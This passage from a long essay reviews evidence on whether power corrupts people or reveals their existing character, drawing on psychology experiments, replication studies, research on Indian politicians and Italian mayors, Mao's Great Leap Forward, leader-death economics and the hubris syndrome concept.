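People who felt powerful showed less inhibition, as the theory predicts, but people in powerful positions showed slightly more. Wei and Jiao explain this by dividing the effect of a position into two parts. A high position makes people feel more powerful, and this feeling reduces inhibition by about 0.09. Yet the overall association between position and inhibition in their model is positive, at about 0.08. The position must therefore also increase inhibition in some way that does not depend on the feeling, and simple arithmetic gives the size of this direct effect:

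direct effect = overall association − effect through feeling = 0.08 − (−0.09) = 0.17

The figure for positions comes from only five samples, with 2,708 people. "Inhibition" is also a misleading name, because Wei and Jiao use it to cover helping, donating and self-sacrifice as well as silence, avoidance and withdrawal. A manager might score higher because she looks after her staff, because she avoids difficult conversations, or both. The most likely explanation is that real positions come with duties and with people who check whether the holder performs them, while remembering being powerful involves neither, but Wei and Jiao do not show that this is the cause.

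Their findings help explain how the three meta-analyses could all be right. Feeling powerful makes people readier to act, and what they do depends on their goals, their duties and who is watching. The good and bad acts could roughly cancel out when averaged over many situations, which would explain why Zhu and colleagues found almost no effect on helping while Sabey and colleagues found power linked to both helping and aggression.

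This explanation could fit almost any result. Whether powerful people behave generously or selfishly, one can say that power strengthened a tendency they already had. Researchers can test the idea only by measuring people's characters before giving them power, as some have done. The finding about visibility is more useful for now, because it leads to a definite prediction. It also goes against the common view that power frees people from caring what others think, since the powerful participants seem to have cared a good deal about their reputations, at least while someone was looking. This modestly supports publicity as a check on power, but rulers, unlike the participants, can often decide what the public sees.

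### Does priming work?

Most of these experiments assume that a few minutes of writing can make someone feel powerful. Heller and Ullrich (2017) tested the recall task in a preregistered study, and it did not work. Other preregistered experiments have had the same result. In one, nearly 300 students rated their own power on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.50 for those who had recalled having power, 4.52 for those who had recalled an ordinary encounter, and 4.64 for those who had recalled being under somebody's power. In another, British adults completed words related to dominance or obedience, and again the groups did not differ significantly. The students typically spent little more than two minutes on the task, and the questions may have measured their lasting sense of power instead of how they felt at that moment. However, other researchers had used the same questions to show that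 priming works.

Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, also struggled to reproduce an earlier finding. Burgmer and Englich had reported that recalling power improved people's golf putting and darts by more than 0.7 standard deviations. Cusack and colleagues repeated the golf experiment twice, once at the original distance and once at double that, and also had people trace drawings on a screen that inverted their movements. Across 603 participants, the improvement was 0.09 standard deviations, and the confidence interval included zero. When they added the original data, the estimate rose to 0.19, with an interval that only just excluded zero.

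The checks on the method are more informative than the scores. In the first golf experiment, independent readers rated the stories about power at 5.4 out of 8 and the ordinary stories at 1.3, so participants had clearly followed the instructions. But when participants rated how much they had felt in charge of the situation they described, the two groups gave nearly the same answer, 3.5 and 3.3 out of 5. Someone chatting with a friend may feel about as much in charge as someone giving orders, even though a reader would see a great difference in power between the two stories.

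The golf result matters here because 66 of the 106 effects in Zhu and colleagues' analysis came from asking people to recall or imagine having power. If this method often fails to change how people feel, a finding of no effect is weak evidence against the theory, and any effect it does produce may come from something other than power. Zhu and colleagues found no significant difference between priming and assigned roles, and Guinote writes that different methods generally have similar effects. But this agreement is reassuring only if at least one of the methods reliably creates power. Assigned roles are more likely to do so because they can give participants real control.

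### Seeing through other people's eyes

Galinsky and colleagues (2006) used the recall task to study perspective-taking, the ability to see a situation as someone else sees it. They asked participants to draw a capital E on their own foreheads as quickly as possible. A person can draw the letter to read correctly from her own point of view or from that of somebody facing her. Participants who had recalled having power were nearly three times as likely as the others to draw it from their own point of view, though the experiment involved fewer than sixty people.

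Many writers on leadership have taken this as evidence that power makes people blind to others. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole et al., 2016) repeated ten psychological experiments with students from twenty universities and colleges, and found no effect of power on how people drew the letter E, despite a much larger sample. Other studies of perspective-taking may still be right, but the original experiment should no longer carry much weight.

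Even a reliable result would have had limited meaning, because the direction of a letter measures whether someone considers what others can see, while a bad ruler more often fails to consider, or care about, what others suffer. Feenstra and colleagues add that the experiment did not specify who the onlooker was. In 58.4 percent of the experimental studies they reviewed, the researchers likewise set the participant's level of power but not that of the person she was dealing with. These experiments can show how people behave towards others in general after thinking about power, but not how they treat someone they have power over.

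### The Stanford prison experiment

The Stanford prison experiment of August 1971 seemed to show that having power changes how people treat others. The psychologist Philip Zimbardo and his colleagues built a mock prison in a Stanford University basement and randomly assigned male students to be guards or prisoners. They had planned to run it for two weeks but stopped after six days, by which time some guards were humiliating the prisoners and several prisoners had broken down. Zimbardo concluded that ordinary young men had become cruel because of the situation he had put them in.

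Thibault Le Texier later went through the experiment's archives and interviewed participants. In *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019), he reported that the experimenters had given the guards precise instructions for treating the prisoners and had let them know what results they expected. The guards had not been told that they were also experimental subjects, so they had reason to think that harshness was part of helping with the research. Zimbardo continued to defend his conclusions against such criticism.

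The archives largely undermine the claim that power alone corrupted the guards. The experiment had no comparison group of guards without instructions, and some guards behaved decently throughout. The guards also took direction from the experimenters while holding power over the prisoners, so they were more like the minister whom William III supposedly ordered to wipe out a clan than like William himself. The experiment is poor evidence about what power does to rulers, though it may help to explain how they find people to carry out their orders.

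### From minutes to years

Despite their faults, the experiments have the advantage of assigning power by chance. But no participant has ever held concentrated power. The experimenter can stop the session, the subordinate can go home, and an ethics committee has ruled out serious harm in advance. A student who plays the manager for an hour may meet her subordinate in the canteen the next day. The experiments study small amounts of power with nearly all the usual checks in place. It's reasonable to suspect that greater power has greater effects, but nobody can calculate the size of those effects from these results.

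The effects of power could grow stronger or weaker over time. A ruler may get used to his office, as people get used to a higher salary, and lose the good feelings that seem to cause much of his boldness. Or he may grow bolder after years without hearing anyone contradict him. Only evidence about people who have held power for a long time can settle this.

The comparison group is another difficulty. Zhu and colleagues compared people made to feel powerful with people made to feel powerless, and many of the original experiments had no neutral group. A difference between the two could come entirely from the powerless participants, who might, for example, be unusually helpful because they feel insecure. To learn how an ordinary citizen changes on becoming a ruler, researchers need to compare powerful people with people in an ordinary state of mind.

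Rulers also spend much of their time with other powerful people, such as ministers, generals and rich supporters. Feenstra and colleagues found that only four of 339 studies examined how powerful people treat each other. They describe work by Hildreth and Anderson in which powerful people who had to work together fought more over status and shared less information than less powerful people did. Approach-inhibition theory may need adjusting for these relationships, because it assumes that power brings safety along with rewards. A dictator who expects a coup can punish almost anyone in the country, yet he has good reason to feel the fear and watchfulness that the theory predicts in people without power.

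## Does power corrupt people, or does it attract and reveal those already inclined to abuse it?

Many revolutionaries who promised to end oppression have gone on to oppress people. Either they changed once they had power, or they never cared about the oppressed as much as they seemed to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI safety, has proposed an evolutionary explanation of how a sincere rebel could change. Wei Dai, another AI safety writer, suspects that their altruism was never real.

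### The sincere revolutionary

Yudkowsky argues that among early humans, a man who used power to take several wives and give his children more of the meat would have left more descendants than one who did not. But nobody would have made him chief if he had announced this plan, and people lie too badly to hide such plans reliably. Natural selection could therefore have favoured young men who honestly believed that the current leaders were corrupt and that the tribe needed to overthrow them. Such a man would sound convincing because he believed what he said. Once in charge, he would find power unexpectedly pleasant, try to keep it, and feel that he deserved the extra wives.

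On this account, the rebel never intends to abuse power, even unconsciously, but he inherits feelings that led his ancestors to abuse it. Yudkowsky guesses that most of the original Communist revolutionaries really did want to help the workers. He also describes being tempted himself, after a reporter wrote a hostile article about him and he realized he could publish an equally one-sided story about the reporter. The thought gave him a rush of pleasure, which he resisted and which faded within minutes. He concludes that corrupt rulers are the same kind of people as everyone else, but also that people can resist the temptation, as he believes George Washington did when he refused a crown.

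Yudkowsky admits that this may be a just-so story, and that it needs revising because forager bands often kept any one man from rising far above the others. A reader objected that a revolutionary's ideals may be harmful from the start. The young Stalin might have agreed, long before he had any power, that communism justified sending opponents to labour camps. He could then have become a tyrant without changing his views.

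Dai suggests that "power reveals" may be at least as true as "power corrupts". His example is Mao Zedong. Some people think Mao was sincerely idealistic in his youth, and his party seemed interested in learning democracy from the West before it committed enormous abuses. Dai concludes that altruism may be a mask that evolution gave humans. On this view, people follow the local morality while it helps them gain power, and stop when they have enough power not to need it.

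Mao's life fits both accounts equally well. To tell them apart, one would have to test a future ruler in private, before he had any power. If he only pretends to be altruistic, he should act selfishly when nobody is watching. Yudkowsky's rebel should pass the test because he means what he says. The wallet experiment is some evidence against the idea that nearly everyone is pretending, since many employees returned a stranger's money when they could easily have kept it. However, people who began by pretending might behave decently out of habit even when they are alone. The two accounts would then hardly differ, because both would describe an altruism that feels real and disappears once a person has power.

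A milder version of Dai's idea is that some people are better than others and power exposes the difference. This version is easier to test. If it is right, measures of people's character before they gain power should predict how they behave once they have it, whereas on Yudkowsky's account even people who score well will often get worse.

### Testing character before giving power

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, gave Swiss business students power over each other's pay. In the first of two experiments, they chose 162 leaders at random from 478 students, and each leader made one anonymous decision. By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points, worth real money, and the follower received 190. The leader could give up 10 points to raise the follower's pay by 20, or take an extra 50 points and lower the follower's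 pay by 60. Some leaders had three followers, who shared the loss. Some had a fourth option, which gave them an extra 150 points and cost their followers 180 in total.

An estimated 39 percent of leaders with one follower and three options enriched themselves at the group's expense. Having three followers raised the figure to 61 percent, a fourth option raised it to 59 percent, and both together raised it to 78 percent. These differences cannot be due to selfish people seeking the job, because the role of leader and the amount of power that came with it were assigned at random.

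The leaders' values may still have stayed the same. The fourth option tripled what a leader could gain, and a student who would not cheat a follower for 50 points might always have been willing to do so for 150. Leaders with three followers took only 20 points from each, which may have felt less cruel than taking 60 from one person. Bendahan and colleagues point out this second problem themselves and compare it to stealing public money, where the loss to each taxpayer is tiny.

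Several weeks before the second experiment, students filled in a personality questionnaire that included an honesty scale. On the day, they said what a responsible leader ought to do, and only about 3 percent chose the option that harmed the group. The researchers told everyone this result. Then 168 leaders made fifteen decisions each, in three stages of five. All of them began with one follower, but 72 of them, chosen at random, gained two more followers in the second stage and the very profitable fourth option in the third.

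Most leaders had said beforehand that taking the extra money was wrong. Among them, 47 percent of those whose power stayed the same never took it during the last two stages, compared with 19 percent of those who gained power. For leaders who gained power, the estimated chance of harming the group in all five decisions of a stage rose from 20 to 25 and then to 39 percent. For leaders whose power didn't change, it stayed between 13 and 15 percent. Most of the rise came in the third stage, when the reward for cheating also rose, so temptation may again explain much of it.

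Students who had scored high on honesty harmed their followers less at first, as the milder version of Dai's idea predicts. But honesty did not significantly reduce the effect of gaining power. This favours Yudkowsky's view, although a study with 72 powerful leaders could easily have missed a modest protective effect, and people may not rate their own honesty accurately on a questionnaire. Character in a broader sense did matter, because power worsened the conduct of high-testosterone leaders more than that of low-testosterone leaders.

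In a similar experiment, reported in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues randomly assigned 177 students to lead others and asked them about moral dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give an overdose of painkillers to a patient in pain. Leaders with an extra way to pay themselves took more money but reasoned about the dilemmas no differently from other leaders. Having more followers made leaders rely less on principles of justice and the common good. These results suggest that people can behave worse merely because they have more opportunity, but also that power over many people can affect how they think about right and wrong.

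### When power seems to bring out the best in people

DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, found a pattern much closer to power revealing people's inclinations than corrupting them. They measured moral identity, meaning how important being caring, fair, generous and so on is to a person's sense of self. In their experiment, described in Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts*, some of the 102 undergraduates wrote about a time when they had felt powerful and others about an ordinary day. Each could then take up to ten points from a shared pool of 500. Taking more points improved a student's chance of winning a $100 lottery, but the researchers would cancel the lottery if the group took more than an undisclosed limit.

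Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points each, whatever their moral identity. Among those who had written about power, students with a weak moral identity took 7.5 points and those with a strong one took only 5.5. Moral identity thus made a difference only when students felt powerful, and feeling powerful made those with a strong moral identity less selfish. DeCelles and colleagues' explanation is that feeling powerful seems to make people with a strong moral identity think more about the moral side of a decision, and people with a weak one think about it less.

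They found something similar among 173 working adults. Smithsonian Magazine reports that among people with a weak moral identity, assertive people were more likely than passive ones to say they had cheated their employer in the past week. The reverse was true among people with a strong moral identity. This evidence is weaker because people who care a great deal about being fair may also be reluctant to admit cheating.

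The two lines of research reach different conclusions about whether good character protects people from power. One possible reason is that the undergraduates who remembered being powerful could take no more than the others, while Bendahan's leaders gained actual control over more people and more money. Feeling powerful may encourage people to act on their ideals as long as they don't have to give up more to do so. A ruler usually does have to give up more, because he can suddenly have things he could never have had before. The recall task has also failed to make people feel powerful in several later studies. For both reasons, Bendahan's experiments are a better guide to rulers, although the leaders in them held power for only a few decisions and faced no rival or risk of discovery.

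Culture also seems to affect what people do with power. Cai, Guinote and Kou (2023) ran four studies with 447 participants in all, and a meta-analysis. They measured corrupt attitudes and gave people chances to abuse their discretion or take bribes. People who held power were more corrupt than those who lacked it if they had an individualist outlook, but less corrupt if they had a collectivist outlook, which puts more weight on the group. Samples from the United Kingdom and China differed in the same way. Nautilus describes a related finding from the United States, where making people feel powerful increased selfishness in European Americans and reduced it in Asian Americans. Feeling powerful also brought to mind words about entitlement for European Americans and words about responsibility for Asian Americans.

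If these results hold up, they count against the view that everyone has the same hidden urge to exploit power. Yudkowsky could answer that culture affects how strongly people resist the urge. But the results are few, and they concern minor powers held briefly. Collectivist values did not keep Mao's rule from becoming murderous, and a ruler's belief that he serves the group may make him harsher toward its supposed enemies.

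### Who wants to hold office?

Experimenters who choose leaders at random learn nothing about who would have sought the position. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2014) studied who wants government jobs among 669 final-year students in Bangalore, India. They reasoned that dishonest applicants can expect to add bribes to a government salary, while able but honest ones may earn more in a private firm because government pay there depends little on ability or performance.

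In one test of dishonesty, each student rolled a die 42 times in private and was paid more for reporting higher numbers. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but one who reported far more sixes than expected by chance probably had. If everyone had reported honestly, about 1 percent of students would have scored above a certain threshold, but 34 percent did. Students who cheated were 6.3 percent more likely to want a government job. Students who gave less to charity in another game were also more likely to want one.

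To check whether cheating at dice is related to misconduct at work, Hanna and Wang gave the same task to 165 government nurses. Hanna and another colleague had already checked the nurses' attendance with surprise visits over two years, as part of a larger experiment. Nurses who reported above-median scores were 7.1 percent more likely to be fraudulently absent, so the task is related to conduct in office, but only weakly. Only 9 percent of the nurses scored above the threshold, a far smaller share than among the students. This is weak evidence against the idea that government work attracts cheats, because the researchers had to pay the nurses in sweets instead of cash and tested them at their workplace, which makes the two groups hard to compare.

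*Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues, 2019) found the opposite in Denmark, one of the least corrupt countries in the world. The participants were 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen. About 60 percent of the Danish state's administrative staff have degrees in these or closely related fields. In each of 40 rounds, a student thought of a number from one to six, watched a die roll on the screen, and then reported the number she had thought of. She won two kroner if the number she reported matched the roll.

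An honest student matches the die one time in six. If a student cheats in a share θ of the rounds, she reports a match in all of those rounds and in one sixth of the rest:

P(match) = θ + (1 − θ)/6 = 1/6 + (5/6)θ

Solving for θ, and using Y for the number of matches she reports, gives an estimate of how often she cheated:

θ = (6/5) × (Y/40 − 1/6)

A student who reported 20 matches, for example, probably cheated in about 40 percent of the rounds. By this measure, students who ranked public administration among their top two career choices cheated 36 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. Between 17 and 23 percent of all the students cheated almost every time, so Denmark has dishonest people, but they tend to prefer jobs outside public administration.

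Money seems to be part of the reason. Danish public servants earn less than comparable private employees, and the students who cared most about pay were both less honest and less interested in public service. Barfort and colleagues also asked students which sector they would choose at different hypothetical salaries, and found that higher public pay would attract more dishonest candidates. This complicates the common advice to pay officials well so that they need no bribes, because a higher salary may make officials less willing to risk their jobs but may also attract less honest applicants.

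The two studies suggest that selection depends on what an office offers. Dishonest people have a reason to apply where officials can easily take bribes, and once hired they may keep the bribery going for the next applicants, but they look elsewhere when posts offer modest pay and few bribes. However, both studies recorded which jobs students wanted and did not follow them into office. Wanting to be a civil servant also differs from wanting to rule a country, because a presidency offers fame, command over others and a place in history even when the salary is modest.

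Popular explanations of bad rulers often cite three personality traits that psychologists call the dark triad: narcissism (inflated self-importance), Machiavellianism (cold manipulation of others) and psychopathy (a lack of empathy and remorse). Bendahan and colleagues did not measure these traits, but they note that people who score low on the honesty scale tend to score higher on all three. Their results suggest that such people would abuse power from the start, and that keeping them out of power would not solve the problem of how it affects everyone else.

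Because the researchers chose leaders at random, their experiments cannot show whether people with dark traits reach the top more often. They do suggest that the same trait could help someone become a leader and make them more corrupt once in power. If so, the contest for power could favour dangerous people even when the candidates as a group are no worse than other people. Such people have less of an advantage in a civil service exam than in a struggle for supporters.

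### An example with invented figures

Attraction and corruption can both be at work, and a simple calculation shows how they add up. Suppose that 100 people in a town of 1,000 would exploit others if they held office. Of these, 30 percent seek office, compared with 10 percent of the other 900:

exploiters among the candidates = 0.30 × 100 = 30

other candidates = 0.10 × 900 = 90

Exploiters make up 10 percent of the town but 25 percent of the candidates (30 of 120). Now suppose that all the candidates serve in turn, and that office corrupts 15 percent of those who were not exploiters to begin with. That adds 13.5 people on average:

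(30 + 13.5) / 120 = 36.25 percent

Selection has added 15 percentage points to the town's original 10 percent, and change in office has added another 11.25 points. A historian with only the officials' records could easily misjudge these shares, because many of the 30 exploiters would have had no earlier chance to exploit anyone and would look like honest people whom office had corrupted.

To remove the effect of selection, the town could draw its officials by lot from all 1,000 people. To remove the effect of change, it could use short terms or rotation, if these really do keep people from getting worse. The table shows what each would achieve if it worked perfectly:

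| Remedy | Exploiters on taking office | Exploiters after serving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 36.25% |
| Lottery | 10% | 23.5% |
| Protection from change in office | 25% | 25% |
| Both | 10% | 10% |

With a lottery, corruption in office adds 13.5 percentage points to the share of exploiters rather than 11.25, because more officials start out honest and can be corrupted. If the town resembled Denmark, and only 5 percent of exploiters sought office, exploiters would make up about 5 percent of candidates but 19 percent of officials after serving. Nearly three quarters of those exploiting officials would have been honest when they took office, so choosing candidates better would do less good than keeping honest officials from becoming corrupt.

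Limiting what officials can do affects both who seeks power and how it changes them. If the law gives the head of the permit office no favours to sell, the job attracts fewer exploiters and tempts honest heads less. Bendahan and colleagues recommend such limits, and the leaders in their study behaved better when they had fewer ways to pay themselves. Limits can also restrain the 10 percent who would exploit others from the start, whom neither choosing leaders by lottery nor shortening their terms would improve.

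## What happens to rulers who stay in power for many years?

Most leaders in laboratory experiments made only a few decisions and had little to gain from cheating. Politicians hold power for years and can keep what they take, but they aren't assigned to office at random. A very close election comes closest to random assignment, because luck largely decides which of two evenly matched candidates wins.

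### What a narrow win is worth

In *The Private Returns to Public Office*, Fisman, Schulz and Vig (2014) tested whether holding office makes Indian state politicians richer. Since 2003, candidates have had to declare what they and their dependent relatives own and owe each time they stand. The researchers compared winners and runners-up from the same constituency who both stood again about five years later. The winners' wealth grew 3 to 5 percent a year faster, and the difference was similar in close races.

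Schulz's doctoral thesis, *Essays in Finance and Economics* (2014), gives a longer account covering 570 such pairs. In four states with a reputation for corruption, narrow winners' wealth grew over 10 percent a year faster than narrow losers', while the other states had no detectable gap. Ministers' wealth grew over 12 percent a year faster than that of other winners. Ministers may be better at making money, so the researchers also compared them with former ministers, and the gap was still about 6 percent a year. The researchers estimated that a minister gained roughly $74,000 a year from office, while a typical state legislator's salary was less than $2,000.

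The state of Bihar provided an even better test. Its February 2005 election produced no government, so the state voted again that autumn, and some seats changed hands. Among politicians who stood again in 2010, Schulz compared 25 who had lost in February and won in autumn with 26 who had done the reverse. The autumn winners' wealth grew by 29 percent a year and the autumn losers' by 16 percent. The comparison covers only 51 people, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

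Other research on India supports this. The Association for Democratic Reforms, which campaigns for cleaner elections there, cites a separate estimate by Rikhil Bhavnani of 4 to 6 percent. In *Private Returns to Bureaucratic Appointments*, Chaudhary and Yuan (2021) studied unelected senior civil servants and found that the value of their assets grew 10 percent a year faster after they moved to an important ministry.

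None of these researchers documented anyone taking a bribe, and the declarations omit any wealth that politicians hid. But official salaries are far too small to explain the gains. It is less clear whether politicians become greedier with time. First-time winners gained nothing over the runners-up, while re-elected incumbents gained more than 12 percent a year. Part of that gap arose because incumbents who lost did badly afterwards. Years in politics may have left them with few other ways to earn a living. The Indian studies are strong evidence that office gives people opportunities to enrich themselves, but they only weakly support the idea that it changes their values.

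### Long-serving mayors

*Tenure in Office and Public Procurement* (Coviello and Gagliarducci, 2017) directly examined how time in office affected the way Italian cities bought roads, schools and other public works between 2000 and 2005. A city sets a maximum price for each job, and firms compete by offering discounts on that price. The study compared cities where the mayor had just won another term with cities where the mayor had just lost to a newcomer.

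An extra term reduced the number of bidders by about 11 percent and the winning discount by about 6 percent. This raised the cost of an average 540,000-euro job by about 3,400 euros, or only 0.6 percent. The largest share of contracts going to any single firm rose by about a quarter. The effect on cost is less certain than the other two effects, because the number of bidders and this share both jump visibly at the line between losing and winning, but the discount does not.

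A reform in March 1993 let the researchers check their results. It limited mayors to two terms but did not count terms already begun, so mayors first elected shortly before the reform could serve one more term than those first elected shortly after it. Comparing these two groups gave somewhat larger effects, with 17 percent fewer bidders for each extra term.

Coviello and Gagliarducci found that each extra term a mayor served added about a month to the delay in finishing a job. Long-serving mayors also tended to pay more for standardised goods and services, whose quality varies little. These findings suggest that experienced mayors were not simply paying more for better work. Coviello and Gagliarducci think the most likely explanation is collusion between mayors and local contractors, though they have no direct evidence of it.

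Their theoretical model of collusion does not require anyone to change. Some mayors and some contractors are willing to collude from the start, but they need time to find each other. Suppose that a willing mayor has a chance q of meeting a willing contractor in each term. The chance that they have met after n terms is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 20 percent, P is 20 percent after one term, 36 percent after two and 49 percent after three. The mayor's conduct gets worse with time, even though he was willing to collude on his first day. Rotating mayors would reduce collusion in this model without improving anyone's character.

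### How rule becomes personal

An Italian mayor has to face voters, courts and newspapers, but an autocrat, a ruler whom voters cannot remove through free and fair elections, has more to fear from the people around him. He usually starts with partners, such as the officers who joined him in a coup or the other members of a party's ruling committee. They share power with him as long as they can refuse or replace him. Rule becomes personal when he, rather than the army or the party, controls appointments, policy and the use of force.

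A ruler can gain control of a ruling committee in small steps. Imagine a committee of seven in which the leader can rely on two colleagues and the other four are independent. He persuades one of the four to help him expel another, perhaps by offering him the victim's ministry, and then fills the empty seat with a follower. The leader now has four reliable votes out of seven, including his own. The man who helped him has given up his own protection, because the independent members can no longer outvote the leader.

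Stalin rose in much this way. As general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party from 1922, he controlled its appointments. He joined Zinoviev and Kamenev against Trotsky, then joined Bukharin against Zinoviev and Kamenev. By 1940 he had ordered the deaths of all four. His successor Khrushchev later told the party that the police had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 full and candidate members of the Central Committee chosen in 1934.

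Purges also change the kind of person who gets promoted. An able general with admirers in the army is useful in a war but could also lead a coup, while a mediocre one who owes everything to the ruler is safer because he would lose his post if the ruler fell. A ruler who fears his own officers more than foreign armies will therefore often choose the mediocre general. He may do so simply to stay alive, without having become crueller or greedier since he took power. But he is partly responsible for the danger, because each purge gives the survivors another reason to want him gone.

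### The dictator's dilemma

Fear protects a ruler from open opposition, but it also keeps people from criticising him, so he cannot tell whether those who praise him support him or are waiting for a chance to remove him. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma. If the ruler responds with more repression, people hide their opinions more carefully and he knows even less. Wintrobe argued that dictators therefore also try to buy loyalty, often by paying supporters more than their support would otherwise cost.

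The same fear makes reports to the ruler about everything else less reliable. Suppose a ruler sets a harvest target and dismisses officials who miss it. A village head whose harvest falls short reports that he has met the target. The county official suspects the truth, but exposing it would make his own county look bad, so he passes the figure on and may raise it to keep up with neighboring counties. The ruler concludes that the policy has succeeded and sets a higher target. An honest report is now more dangerous than it was a year earlier, because it would reveal that the previous report was false.

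A long-serving ruler can send inspectors to check what his officials tell him, but the inspectors fear him too. A free press would help more, since editors do not depend on him for promotion, but his opponents would also learn from it how many other people oppose him. His ignorance is partly a choice, because he could have better information if he accepted a greater risk of losing power.

### Mao and the Great Leap Forward

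Mao Zedong was already making his control personal in the early 1940s, when his Communist party governed a poor region around the town of Yan'an and was at war with Japan. In 1943 the party leadership gave him the final say in its central secretariat. In a "rectification" campaign that began in 1942, party members had to study approved texts, including Mao's own, and criticise themselves in front of colleagues. Security officers forced many innocent people to confess to spying. The party arrested the writer Wang Shiwei, who had complained about the privileges of senior officials, and executed him in 1947.

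Senior colleagues could still slow Mao down after the Communists took power in 1949. In 1956, the prime minister Zhou Enlai and the economic planner Chen Yun cut back investment plans that they considered reckless. Mao disliked this but let it happen. In 1957 he invited people to criticise the party and then turned on the critics, and the party punished more than half a million people as "rightists". Early in 1958 he attacked Zhou and Chen for their caution in 1956, and both criticised themselves.

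With these obstacles gone, Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a plan to industrialise China within a few years. The party moved peasants into huge communes and set many of them to making steel in small furnaces, most of it useless. Officials competed to report record harvests. The government announced that the harvest of 1958 had reached 375 million tonnes of grain, when the true figure was about 200 million. No single official needed to tell an enormous lie to produce that error. If communes, counties, prefectures and provinces had each added 17 percent to the figure they received, the result would have been almost the same:

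200 × 1.17⁴ ≈ 375

The state took grain from the villages as though the reported harvests were real, and people starved. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a private letter about the failures of the Great Leap Forward. Mao circulated the letter to other leaders, denounced Peng, dismissed him and began a new campaign against officials who shared Peng's doubts. Deaths peaked in 1960. *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems* (Selten, 2023) gives a range of 15 to 55 million deaths for the whole disaster.

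This could have happened without a change in Mao's values. In 1927, before he governed anyone, he wrote that the countryside needed a period of terror, and Wang Shiwei's fate shows how Mao treated a critic when his power was still limited.

False information explains the first year of the Great Leap Forward better than the later ones. In 1958, Mao seems to have believed that China had so much grain that it would have to find uses for the surplus. By April 1959 he was telling officials to stop exaggerating, and in July Peng Dehuai told him that the policy was failing. Mao could have learned more if he had wanted to, but he punished Peng, which taught other officials to keep quiet.

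The loss of constraints explains more than a change in the ruler's values. Mao wanted rapid growth in both 1956 and 1958. His colleagues held him back in 1956 but did not dare to in 1958, when he launched the Great Leap Forward. A man in his sixties is unlikely to have acquired new values in two years, whereas his colleagues' power had visibly weakened. When they regained some influence after the famine, they undid much of the Leap, although Mao had not renounced his aims.

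### What happens when a ruler dies

Economic growth in China averaged 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent after his death in 1976 (Jones and Olken, 2005, *Do Leaders Matter?*). Mao's own character may have mattered little, since another leader in his position might have done the same, and countries also change for other reasons. A slump may also help to bring down a ruler. Jones and Olken therefore studied 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accidents between 1945 and 2000, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. They compared growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after.

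If leaders made no difference, growth would change no more around these deaths than it usually does. The researchers calculated a ratio, J, which should be about 1 in that case. It was 1.312, which means that the changes in growth had a variance 31 percent higher than chance would produce. They used this to estimate θ, the difference in annual growth that comes from a leader who is one standard deviation better than average. With σ for the ordinary variation in growth (0.060), T for the number of years (5), and the assumption that a leader's quality does not predict his successor's:

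θ = σ × √((J − 1)/T) = 0.060 × √(0.312/5) ≈ 0.015

A better leader of this kind adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth every year. The figure is 2.1 points for autocrats alone, and there is no detectable effect for democratic leaders. The effect is strongest among autocrats who rule without political parties or a legislature. A ruler's character and ideas seem to matter most when nobody can stop him, which is a good reason to care who gets concentrated power. However, *Leader Value Added*, a later study of individual leaders, notes that this kind of result reveals little about any particular leader's contribution, so it cannot show how much of China's slow growth Mao caused.

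Jones and Olken also found that economic growth did not recover most after the deaths of the rulers who had been in power longest. It should have if power makes rulers steadily worse, as Acton's sentence might suggest. Across all 57 deaths, growth was on average almost unchanged. This counts against the idea that every long-serving ruler gradually ruins the economy. It is weaker evidence about cruelty, because a ruler can imprison more of his critics every year while the economy grows.

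### Hubris syndrome

David Owen, who trained as a neurologist and served as British foreign secretary from 1977 to 1979, thinks that holding power for a long time can damage a leader's personality. *Hubris syndrome* (Owen, 2008) describes a condition that becomes more likely the longer leaders hold power and the more of it they have, and that usually fades after they leave office. Owen named David Lloyd George, Margaret Thatcher, George W. Bush and Tony Blair as sufferers.

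In 2009, Owen and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed 14 symptoms of hubris syndrome after reviewing a century of American presidents and British prime ministers. A diagnosis requires at least three, including one of the five they consider unique to the syndrome. Those five include identifying oneself with the nation, speaking of oneself as "we", and ignoring a policy's cost because one is sure it is morally right. The other nine overlap with personality disorders, especially narcissistic personality disorder. Owen and Davidson admitted that they did not know exactly how the syndrome relates to that disorder.

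A more basic problem with the diagnosis is that Owen and Davidson did not examine the leaders. They relied on public records and biographies, which tend to describe the same stubbornness as courage if a policy succeeds and as recklessness if it fails. Owen was also a politician judging other politicians, and he had led a party that opposed Thatcher. Other illnesses complicate the diagnosis too. Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, reports that Owen saw hubristic traits in Theodore Roosevelt but thought that Roosevelt also had bipolar disorder.

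Selten, a psychiatrist who wants the syndrome officially recognised, concedes that leaders who have it are very unlikely to cooperate with researchers, so psychiatrists can't jointly interview them to check whether they agree on the diagnosis. He suggests following successful young politicians over time, which would also show whether they were arrogant before they had power. Some researchers have analysed leaders' speech instead of interviewing them, as *The Hungarian hubris syndrome* did with Hungarian prime ministers. According to Selten, such studies found that affected leaders say "we" more often relative to "I". But prime ministers have ordinary reasons to say "we" when they speak for a government, and a speech test can be no more reliable than the earlier judgment about which leaders were affected.

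Owen and Selten also disagree about whether the symptoms last after a leader loses power. Owen says they usually fade. Selten says that, anecdotally, the lack of self-criticism often lasts, though he knows of no systematic study. If the symptoms do fade, that suggests they are a reaction to flattery and isolation rather than a lasting change in character. "Hubris syndrome" is a useful description of how some powerful people behave, but it does not yet explain why they behave that way.

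Owen and Davidson's practical advice does not depend on the diagnosis. The Psychologist reports that they put most of their immediate hope in political systems that limit leaders' terms and hold them accountable, and that they also say leaders should be able to bear being laughed at.

### Rulers who leave

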